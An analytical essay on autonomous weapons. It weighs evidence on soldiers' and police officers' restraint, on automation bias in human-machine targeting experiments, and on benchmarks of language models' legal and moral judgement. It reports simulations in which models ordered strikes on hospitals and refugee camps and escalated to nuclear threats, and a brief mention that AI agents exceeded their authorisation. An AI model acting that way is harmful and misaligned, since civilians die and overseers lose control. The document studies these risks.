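Marshall said he had learned this by interviewing infantry companies soon after they fought. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of such a count. An officer who had accompanied him to many of the interviews did not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the same war, and found little evidence that their men were unwilling to shoot. This evidence suggests that Marshall's figure was closer to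 a guess than a measurement.

Dave Grossman's *On Killing* (1995) popularised the Vietnam figure of about 90 per cent that Heller uses. Grossman credited the rise to more realistic training, in which soldiers shot at man-shaped targets. But the Vietnam figure depends on what veterans later said about themselves, and without a reliable figure for the Second World War, there may have been no rise to explain.

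Even a reliable firing rate would not measure mercy, since fear or a bad position can also keep soldiers from firing. Arkin cites a finding that half of the American F-86 pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns, but some of them may never have got close enough to an enemy aircraft. Soldiers who fire and deliberately miss would also be counted as willing to kill.

### My Lai

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed 347 unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam by the US Army's count, or 504 by the Vietnamese count. The soldiers could see that many of their victims were old people, women and small children, so misidentification does not explain the massacre. Their officers had led them to expect that everyone left in the village would be an enemy fighter or a sympathiser.

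Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter with two crewmen, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. He marked wounded villagers with smoke so that soldiers would help them, then saw soldiers killing the wounded. When he saw troops advancing on villagers who had fled to a bunker, he landed between them. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they started shooting the villagers, persuaded the people to come out, and called in other helicopters to fly them to safety. Andreotta later pulled a child alive from a ditch full of bodies. Thompson's angry report helped bring about an order to stop the killing.

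Critics and defenders of autonomous weapons can both use this case. Dozens of men with every human capacity took part in the killing or let it happen, while a few refused to fire and one crew intervened. If compassion is a safeguard, it failed in most of the people there. But one man's compassion saved perhaps ten people at the bunker, and probably others by getting the operation stopped, so the number of soldiers who behaved well is a poor measure of how much difference compassion made.

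Arkin proposes that robots working alongside soldiers could watch for crimes and report them, which might deter some people. Thompson also reported what he saw, but the Army hid the massacre from the public for more than a year. He saved the people at the bunker by threatening to shoot his own side, and no army is likely to let a machine do that.

### Police officers and the shooting task

Psychologists have studied police shootings more closely, mostly with a video game that Joshua Correll and colleagues introduced in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). A Black or white man suddenly appears against a background such as a park, holding either a gun or something harmless like a telephone. The participant must press one button to shoot or another to hold fire, usually in well under a second.

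Participants won 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. If *p* is the probability that the man is armed, shooting earns 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) points on average, and holding fire earns 5(1 − *p*) − 40*p*. Shooting is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is greater than one third, even if the man is probably unarmed. This may suit an experiment about danger, but it would be an alarming rule for a police force.

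The participants were students and other members of the public, although Heller describes them as police officers. They were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he was white. When the researchers shortened the time limit, participants mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well whether the man was Black or white, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man.

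Later experiments with police officers gave mixed results. In 2005 Ashby Plant and Michelle Peruche found that officers in Florida were at first more likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects by mistake than unarmed white ones, but that the difference disappeared after long practice with a program in which race did not predict who was armed. Correll and colleagues reported in 2007 that race affected how quickly officers reacted, much as it did with civilians, but had much less effect on whom they chose to shoot. Lois James and colleagues used a more realistic simulator, with life-size video and a modified handgun. They found in 2016 that officers in Spokane were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects by mistake.

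Training may protect officers from a bias that untrained people show. Officers may also take special care with Black suspects when they know researchers are watching. The laboratory results are not enough to establish how officers act on the street.

Fear has a clearer effect. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues tested 36 officers in 2012 with a video in which suspects either drew a gun or surrendered. In some trials a machine could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. Heller reports that the added anxiety almost doubled their rate of wrong decisions, to nearly 20 per cent, and that they shot about one surrendering suspect in five. A robot with no fear of being hit would at least lack this reason to fire early. But in these experiments a suspect appears without warning and the officer can only shoot or hold fire. A real officer can often take cover, talk, or call for help, and the best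 decision may come several minutes before anyone reaches for a gun.

Field studies examine real encounters, but researchers learn about them mainly from police reports. The economist Roland Fryer found no racial difference in police shootings among people whom Houston officers had already stopped or tried to arrest, although he found large differences in lesser kinds of force elsewhere. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo objected in 2020 that this method can hide bias. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the Black people in the records will on average be less dangerous than the white people, so equal rates of shooting would be evidence of unequal treatment.

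### Killings that nobody records

Armies and police forces write reports when somebody fires a weapon. When nobody fires, there is often no death, complaint or investigation. Soldiers may also have reason to keep quiet about a man they spared, because their commander could ask why they let him go.

The case of the girl with the goats shows how hard it would be to fill this gap. Scharre's team never considered shooting her, so there was no decision to report. If a researcher had later asked the men how often they had chosen not to kill someone, they might have left her out. We know her story because Scharre became a writer on autonomous weapons and told it years later. Stories that survive this way are likely to be unusual. Warner and colleagues similarly found, in a review of how military ethics is taught, that writers often discussed whether soldiers on a secret mission should shoot an innocent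 child who might give them away, but rarely discussed the civilians soldiers meet every day.

A small American survey gives some idea of what the records leave out. Anthony Pinizzotto and colleagues surveyed about 300 police officers and reported in 2012 that roughly 70 per cent had at least once in their careers chosen not to fire when they legally could have. About 20 per cent had fired during such an incident. Officers may remember these moments too favourably, and some will have been wrong about the law. Even so, restraint appears to be much more common than shooting, at least among those officers.

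Nobody has a comparable figure for soldiers. This weakens Heller's claim that soldiers deliberately kill far more civilians than their compassion saves, because investigators have counted some of the murders but hardly any of the civilians spared. It equally weakens the claim by critics that compassion is a key safeguard. Better records are possible. Some American police departments now require officers to report each time they point a gun at someone, so the reports include people an officer was ready to shoot but did not.

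## Experiments on people who decide with machine advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the *Vincennes* crew's disregard for their ship's computers as an example of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's output and trust one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Automation bias is the opposite mistake, trusting the machine too much. Psychologists call it an error of commission when an operator acts on wrong advice, and an error of omission when an operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

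Both tendencies matter for decision-support systems. The person who approves the software's targets adds delay but no judgement unless he sometimes rejects targets, and rejects the right ones.

Experimenters usually ask for a first answer, show the participant some advice, and then let him change his answer. A participant who abandons a correct answer to match wrong advice has shown automation bias. One who keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice may distrust machines or may be sure of himself. The overall rate of switching is ambiguous because it counts good changes together with bad ones. The method also misses errors of omission, since it tests people only after the machine has given advice.

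### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They then received advice and could change their answers.

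The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and they randomly varied whether the advice was right. This made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points. Participants switched more often for the human analyst than for the algorithm when the adviser was described as well tested, but less often when it was described as still in testing. Skill made a larger difference, as those who had got every practice round right switched after 18 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

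Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how much people knew about AI, which they measured with a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience, such as whether the person had ever written computer code. People who scored lowest had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those who scored highest. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

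The differences are small, and few people were near the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The curve also covers all reliance on the algorithm, not just mistaken reliance. The advice was wrong about as often as it was right, so people in the middle of the scale accepted more good advice as well as more bad. The participants who had done poorly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. In that group, about half of the changes made by people with little background in AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent of those made by people with the most background.

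### Random advice about drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot claimed to analyse the images, but it disagreed at random in half of the trials. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction left by a drone strike.

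The first experiment tested 135 university students and the second 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

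The 58 and 67 per cent include changes to answers that were wrong in the first place, but we can still use them to estimate roughly how often people gave up a correct answer. When the robot disagreed, a participant could end up right either by keeping a correct answer or by changing a wrong one. In every 100 disagreements, the students changed about 58 answers and ended up right about 54 times. Both counts include the wrong answers they changed, so the difference of four means that they gave up about four more correct answers than they kept, or slightly more than half of their correct answers. For the online adults the difference was 26, which means that they gave up at least 63 per cent of theirs.

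Horowitz and Kahn's switching rate of 23 per cent looks much lower at least partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. If the adviser disagreed about half the time, and participants rarely switched when it agreed, they switched in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

Switching was reasonable given what the participants believed. They were only moderately confident in their first answers, and the online group rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. People who think an adviser's judgement is better than their own should change their minds when the adviser disagrees. The participants' mistake was to think so highly of a robot that had shown no evidence of skill and had told them it could be wrong.

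The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Students deferred as much to a life-sized robot in the room as to a projection of it on a screen. Online, participants changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a human-like robot that talked to them, 68.9 per cent with a plain machine that talked in the same way, and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed its verdicts as text. The small difference seems to have come from conversation rather than a human shape.

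More reassuringly, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so bad advice to hold fire swayed them more easily than bad advice to kill. But the task was a memory test for symbols, and participants who were unsure could not look again. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military targeting and call for tests with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

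### Officer cadets and serving personnel

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all rounds and the civilians in 9 per cent. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials, switching nearly twice as often for one described as well tested.

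The researchers think military education may explain the gap, but they did not test this. The cadets were volunteers from one country, and they took part three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, and neither of these predicted who would follow wrong advice, so knowledge of AI does not obviously explain the gap either.

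The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because the "rejections" probably include many rounds in which a participant had been right from the start and had nothing to change. The researchers analysed 1,592 rounds for the civilians, which is about the number of easier rounds in which this group received any advice from the algorithm.

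In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 cadets in Australia to protect a patrol with a remotely controlled gun. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. The cadets had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels imitating object-recognition software, which could be right or wrong. Correct labels did not detectably improve the cadets' decisions, nor did incorrect ones detectably worsen them. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a small effect, but the cadets showed nothing like the deference seen in the drone experiments, possibly because they could see the stranger's hands for themselves.

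For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He reports no sign of automation bias but warns against relying too much on a single study.

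This is the most important evidence against the fear that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes, because it comes from military personnel making the kind of decision at issue. But comparing two sources of advice shows only which one people trust more. An officer who approves nearly everything his colleagues recommend, and slightly less of what the software recommends, would count as averse to algorithms but would still be a poor check on either source. The participants also knew that nobody would die. Real officers may be more careful than the participants, or more hurried, as in the disputed reports that Israeli officers approved targets in Gaza within seconds.

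Some people object specifically to moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of a military dilemma, participants advised by a robot often doubted that it understood right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Those who followed the advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die, but they may have found those reasons more persuasive because the robot had already recommended the same choice.

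### What might reduce the bias

In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants had less time to look and switched three to four percentage points more often. But the researchers also hid more of the aircraft in those rounds, so the shorter time may not have been the cause, and giving people more time may not reduce switching.

Another common proposal is to make operators commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft and drone experiments did this, and many still abandoned a correct judgement. Committing first may have helped, but we can't tell without a comparison group that saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further by requiring a period of deliberation or showing advice only to people who ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that forced people to think reduced overtrust, though the task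 was planning healthy meals.

General warnings about a machine's reliability have had mixed results. People deferred to the robot even though it told them it was fallible. The label "still undergoing testing" barely affected the public, but it roughly halved switching among the West Point cadets. A system could instead display a confidence level for each target. That should help an operator decide which recommendations to check, but only if the confidence level is lower when the machine is more likely to be wrong.

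Explanations can change how much people trust a machine without making their trust more accurate. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap between the software and the human officers. Whether that is an improvement or a danger depends on how good the software's recommendations are. Kahn and colleagues point out that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

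The gap of about ten percentage points between cadets and civilians is the largest difference that might be due to training, but only an experiment that trains some people and not others could confirm the cause. The evidence that accountability reduces errors is more direct. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. An army could copy this by reviewing approvals afterwards, provided it investigates the strikes that went wrong rather than just counting how many targets each officer approved.

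Making a machine more reliable may worsen automation bias. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system get 500 targets right has little reason to examine the next one closely. States negotiating in Geneva have drafted a duty to reduce automation bias, and that duty will be hardest to fulfil for the most reliable systems.

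### Whether the approver is worth keeping

These experiments weaken the claim that a decision is based on human judgement whenever a person has approved it. In the drone experiments, people gave up correct judgements for worthless ones. Critics of autonomous weapons who would accept a person pressing a button need to show that the person would notice a mistake.

Defenders cannot conclude that the machine should decide alone, because the participants did better than the robot would have done without them. The robot chose at random and was right half the time. Participants almost always kept their answers when it agreed with them, so over all the trials the students were right about 63 per cent of the time and the online adults about 53 per cent, though both groups would have done better without advice.

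When the machine is more accurate, whether a human approver helps depends on which mistakes matter most. Suppose that software recommends 1,000 strikes, each of which would kill one person. In 900 cases the target is a fighter, and in 100 it is a civilian mistaken for one. A badly biased approver refuses only 20 of the 100 mistaken strikes, but also refuses 45 of the correct ones. He reduces the number of correct decisions from 900 to 875. But he also saves 20 civilians and spares 45 fighters, so most people who care about civilian deaths would want to keep him.

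The approver could still do harm indirectly, by making the other 80 civilian deaths possible, if the commander would not have used the software without someone to check it. Kahn and colleagues add that an army can instruct personnel, through its standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with the army and not with the operator's psychology.

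An approver is most likely to be useful when he can check the target for himself. The Australian cadets could see whether the stranger held a gun, while the participants in the drone experiments had only an uncertain memory to check the robot's verdict against. An officer who approves a strike on a name from a database, with no independent evidence about the man, is more like the drone participants. A police officer facing a suspect is more like the cadets, unless the only reason to think the suspect dangerous is that a computer has matched his face to a photograph.

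## Tests of what machines can do

An officer who cannot check a target himself depends on how well the machine has judged it. Whether or not machines feel anything, researchers can test whether they behave as if they recognised a situation, understood a person's intention or cared about sparing a life. In 2009, Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated the "ethical governor", an early attempt to build such behaviour into a weapon. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), people generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

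### The ethical governor

The governor is a program that stands between a weapon's control software and its trigger. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Each time the control software proposes a shot, the governor checks it in four steps:

1. It turns the sensor readings, the map and the mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
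2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the shot and reports the reason.
3. It looks for an obligation to fire, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If it finds none, it blocks the shot.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and buildings. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries each release position that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one that does the least damage. If the damage is still too great for a target of that importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon will do, it blocks the shot.

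The prototype from Arkin's team rated each target's importance from 1 to 5. It allowed no collateral damage for a target rated 1, and up to "high" damage for a target rated 5. The team made these values up for the demonstration, but someone would also have to judge how much harm is excessive to set real ones.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because it classed cemeteries as cultural property. A human soldier might have spared the men because they were burying a friend, but the governor had no rule about mourning and could have let the drone fire if they had met in an open field. In another simulation, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release position that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

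The third step partly answers Shany and Shereshevsky's worry that machines would attack everyone they legally can, since the governor never fires just because a shot is lawful. But if an order obliges it to fire and no prohibition applies, it cannot spare anyone out of mercy.

Arkin openly assumed that the weapon's sensors could tell fighters from civilians. The sensors supply a label and a degree of certainty, and the governor checks only that the certainty exceeds a threshold people set before the mission. If the sensors confidently label a shepherd as a fighter, the governor can work as designed and still let the weapon kill the shepherd. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises this objection about wars in which fighters don't wear uniforms.

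*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) recounts how later designs improved the reasoning. Some simulate the results of each possible action before choosing one, and others combine learned estimates of risk with written rules. Louise Dennis and colleagues developed ways to verify a governor's decisions mathematically. But a proof that the governor obeys its rules does not show that the statements it starts from are true.

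### Reading beliefs and intentions

Psychologists use *false-belief tasks* to test whether children can keep track of what somebody else thinks. In a well-known example, a boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is away someone moves it to a green one. A child who understands Maxi's mistake will say that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers gave language models stories about characters with false beliefs. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, and another study in 2024 found it better than people at understanding irony. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to the stories could easily mislead an older model, GPT-3.5. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate inside. When Ullman changed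 such stories so that the character could see the truth, for instance by making the bag transparent, the model often still gave the character a false belief.

Newer models do better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the leading ones match people on many of these tests but still make mistakes when the tests are reworded in simple ways. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that they still score below people on harder tests, though part of the gap may have little to do with reasoning about beliefs. GPT-4o came close to human scores on two of the tests when a separate program kept track of where everyone and everything was.

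Tests based on stories also leave the model as an observer. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead had models play an inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does well by predicting the employer, who is trying to predict the employee. People and models both played the employee against a computer program, but the people believed they were playing another person. The researchers also told some models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own.

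| Model | Average payoff, usual instructions | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | no better than chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 human players, as did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. The others did worse. GPT-5 did better than 184 people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

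A model can earn a good payoff without understanding its opponent. Gemini and DeepSeek earned much more when told to predict first, but their predictions were no better than guesses, so the instruction must have helped them in some other way. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5 understood its opponents, because it adjusted its reasoning to how sophisticated each one was.

These results count against the broadest claims about what machines can never do, including Human Rights Watch's conjecture that predicting people requires emotions. GPT-5 presumably has no emotions, yet it can work out what a character in a story believes and adapt to an opponent trying to outguess it. So some kinds of intention-reading do not require emotions. But the opponents in these games were programs with fixed methods, each choosing from two or three possible moves. A soldier at a checkpoint has to read a frightened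 stranger's face, walk and hand movements, and a machine that does well in the games could still do this badly.

### From a description to a camera

In tests that use stories, the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. A written version of Human Rights Watch's example would state that a mother is screaming and that her children are holding guns. A robot in the street would have to detect these things itself, among parked cars, shadows and other people shouting.

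Published tests of whether machines can recognise a surrender on video seem to be rare, so Sparrow's 2015 forecast that such recognition would stay difficult for decades is still largely untested. Researchers know more about simpler tasks, such as recognising a person or a gun. In 2017 a group at MIT made a plastic turtle with a surface pattern designed to exploit the weaknesses of a standard image classifier, which labelled it as a rifle from almost every angle.

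Deceiving a machine may not even take technical skill. Scharre has described how US Marines tested a robot's cameras for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent days training the system on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system had learned what Marines look like when they walk, which was little help in detecting them when they moved differently or hid their appearance. A human sentry would surely have noticed a moving box, even if he had never seen one before.

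Newer software might catch all eight, and human sentries can be fooled too. But these failures show why a high score under familiar conditions is weak evidence that a machine will detect an enemy who is trying to hide. An enemy can also use the same errors to cause a massacre, for instance by making a machine mistake a bus full of civilians for a military vehicle.

Even without deception, an accurate detector can be dangerous when hostile people are rare, as they were in the market with 20 fighters. If a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time watches 10,000 people, of whom 100 are hostile, it flags 95 hostile people and 495 harmless ones, so only about 16 per cent of the people it flags are hostile. This problem could easily go unnoticed in a laboratory test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless people, where 95 per cent of those flagged would be hostile.

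For nine in ten flagged people to be hostile, the machine could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 940, rather than one in 20. If a second detector with the same accuracy checked the 590 flagged people and made its mistakes independently, about 90 hostile and 25 harmless people would remain, so nearly four in five would be hostile. But two programs that analyse the same blurred picture will tend to make the same mistakes. A person who walks over and asks a question collects new evidence, and so could a robot that moved closer.

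The same arithmetic applies to a human lookout who is right 95 per cent of the time, though he may know from common sense that hostile people are rare where he is standing. Engineers can give a machine this information as a number, if somebody knows the number and updates it when the machine moves.

### Applying the law of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests legal judgement with 136 anonymous scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The scenarios included human shields, protected buildings and attacks that might harm too many civilians. Nine language models played the commander and wrote a plan for each scenario. Military law experts wrote checklists of what a lawful plan had to respect. The table gives results for the five models that could also be set to reason explicitly before answering.

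| Model | Legal constraints respected | With explicit reasoning | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% | 0.7% |

Even a model with the best of these scores, 92 per cent, will respect all three constraints in a plan only about 78 per cent of the time, assuming that its mistakes are independent. Across all nine models, disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent. The large commercial models mostly made subtle mistakes about proportionality, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

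Models that mentioned the relevant legal constraint usually complied with it, so most violations seem to have come from failing to identify that a rule applied. This is a failure of common sense as the term is used here. Explicit reasoning helped because a model that writes out its reasons is more likely to mention the hospital.

The exact figures are hard to trust for several reasons. Three of the tested models, Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, marked the answers, so they were partly marking their own work. On a sample of 27 scenarios, Claude and GPT-5.4 each agreed with the human experts 25 times and DeepSeek 23 times. A judge that disagrees with the experts in 7 to 15 per cent of cases cannot reliably rank models that differ by three or four points. Li and colleagues also date all the tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 only in March, which is hard to explain unless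 the researchers had early access. Heller could also fairly ask whether a tired captain would reach 92 per cent, since Li and colleagues give no score for human officers.

The gap between large and small models is too wide for such problems to explain. The gap matters because a weapon that may lose its radio link must carry its own software, and large models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry. Engineers can compress a model to fit, but compression cut the score of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, from 31 to 7.5 per cent. Even compressed, the small models took about 20 seconds to answer.

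Li and colleagues also gave the models worse intelligence reports. When they removed 40 per cent of the information, Claude's score for the tactical quality of its plans fell from 0.84 to 0.74 out of 1. When they replaced the same share with contradictory reports, it fell to 0.48. The models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. They tended to pick one report and ignore the other, or to compare troop numbers when facts about terrain and civilians were missing. The scores measure tactics, so they do not show how many more unlawful attacks the models would have ordered. But the law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a machine that ignores contradictions will not detect the doubt.

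Police officers have to apply human rights law, and models seem to be worse at that. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenarios that human rights lawyers and other professionals had annotated. Overall scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.58 out of 1. The scenarios cover human rights obligations in general, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well a model can identify when an officer may shoot.

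### Restraint and kind words

A machine that recognises a hospital may still attack it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises, each with one language model playing all six countries. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list explicitly named strikes on a refugee camp, a hospital and a residential city, so the models did not have to identify these targets themselves.

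LLaMA-3.1 ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. Each simulation contained up to 252 choices, so the rates per choice were much lower. On average, LLaMA-3.1 attacked a civilian target about once in 73 choices, and Gemini-2.5 once in 280. A commander who bombed a refugee camp once in 280 decisions would still be a war criminal. Estimated civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets, such as power stations, also rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

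These are old models, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Newer models also escalated in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). All of them made nuclear threats, though all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and a random element in the simulation escalated both choices to all-out nuclear war. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender. They sometimes became less aggressive, but none ever made a concession, even when it was losing. One explanation the study offers is that they treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation, whatever it would have saved.

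Language models do much better when people rate how caring the models sound. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to 195 medical questions that patients had posted online. The professionals rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 per cent of the doctors'. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues reported in 2025 that people found a model's replies to personal stories more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from the model. In studies by Matan Rubin and colleagues from the same year, however, people found the same reply less empathetic if they believed a machine had written it.

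But a model gives up nothing by writing a kind reply. In decisions about force, compassion matters because it can lead someone to give up a military advantage, as the soldiers at Anzio did. A fair test would present a machine with a lawful target and a reason for pity, then check whether it held its fire. Existing tests are not designed for this, and in some of them mercy would probably lower the score. Li and colleagues, for example, gave points for identifying every priority target and for keeping one's own forces safe, so a model that spared a bathing enemy soldier might well have lost marks.

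### Who interprets the order

The governor applies its prohibitions as fixed logic, so engineers can check that it will always obey them. A language model has to interpret rules written in ordinary words, and training makes it likely but not certain to follow them. An AI *agent* is a language model connected to tools that plans and carries out its own steps towards a goal. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do.

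The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents also change where human judgement takes place. She focuses mainly on agents that combine battlefield data for a commander. Older software could search only for things programmers had specified in advance, but a commander could tell an agent in plain language that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent would choose which sensors to use and how much weight to give each one. It might find that three cameras had picked up a little blue that matched the hostage's clothes, and conclude that she was probably on the second truck.

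An agent built on a language model has to interpret what the commander wants and break it into smaller goals, which it may reorder as the situation changes. It remembers earlier missions, so it may accept weaker evidence today because similar evidence proved right last week. It also decides when to ask a person for help. Even if programmers write a rule about when it must ask, the model may have to decide whether the rule applies.

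Davidovic concludes that using such agents to prepare lethal decisions is incompatible with context-appropriate human judgement and control, the standard in the text that states are negotiating in Geneva. She argues that this holds even if a person approves the final strike, because someone who approves a strike based on an agent's summary has not made the judgement that mattered most. She compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's omission best explains why an innocent man was charged.

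The analogy works well when the officer sees only the summary. It is weaker if he has access to the camera images and time to look at them. Commanders have always depended on what their staff chose to tell them, so Davidovic's argument is really about the loss of the analysts' judgement rather than the commander's. The judgement of the people who sifted the evidence was part of the explanation for a strike, and that part contains no human judgement once an agent replaces them.

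She answers two other objections. She argues that human judgement during an agent's design and testing is not enough, because an agent that rewrites its own plan can end up too far from anything its designers or commander intended. She also argues that people cannot supervise the agent as it works, because it makes too many decisions too quickly, and any system that could keep up would probably need AI of its own. This second reply seems too pessimistic about slower operations. A crew under missile attack could not examine the agent's main inferences, but a team searching for a hostage over several hours could.

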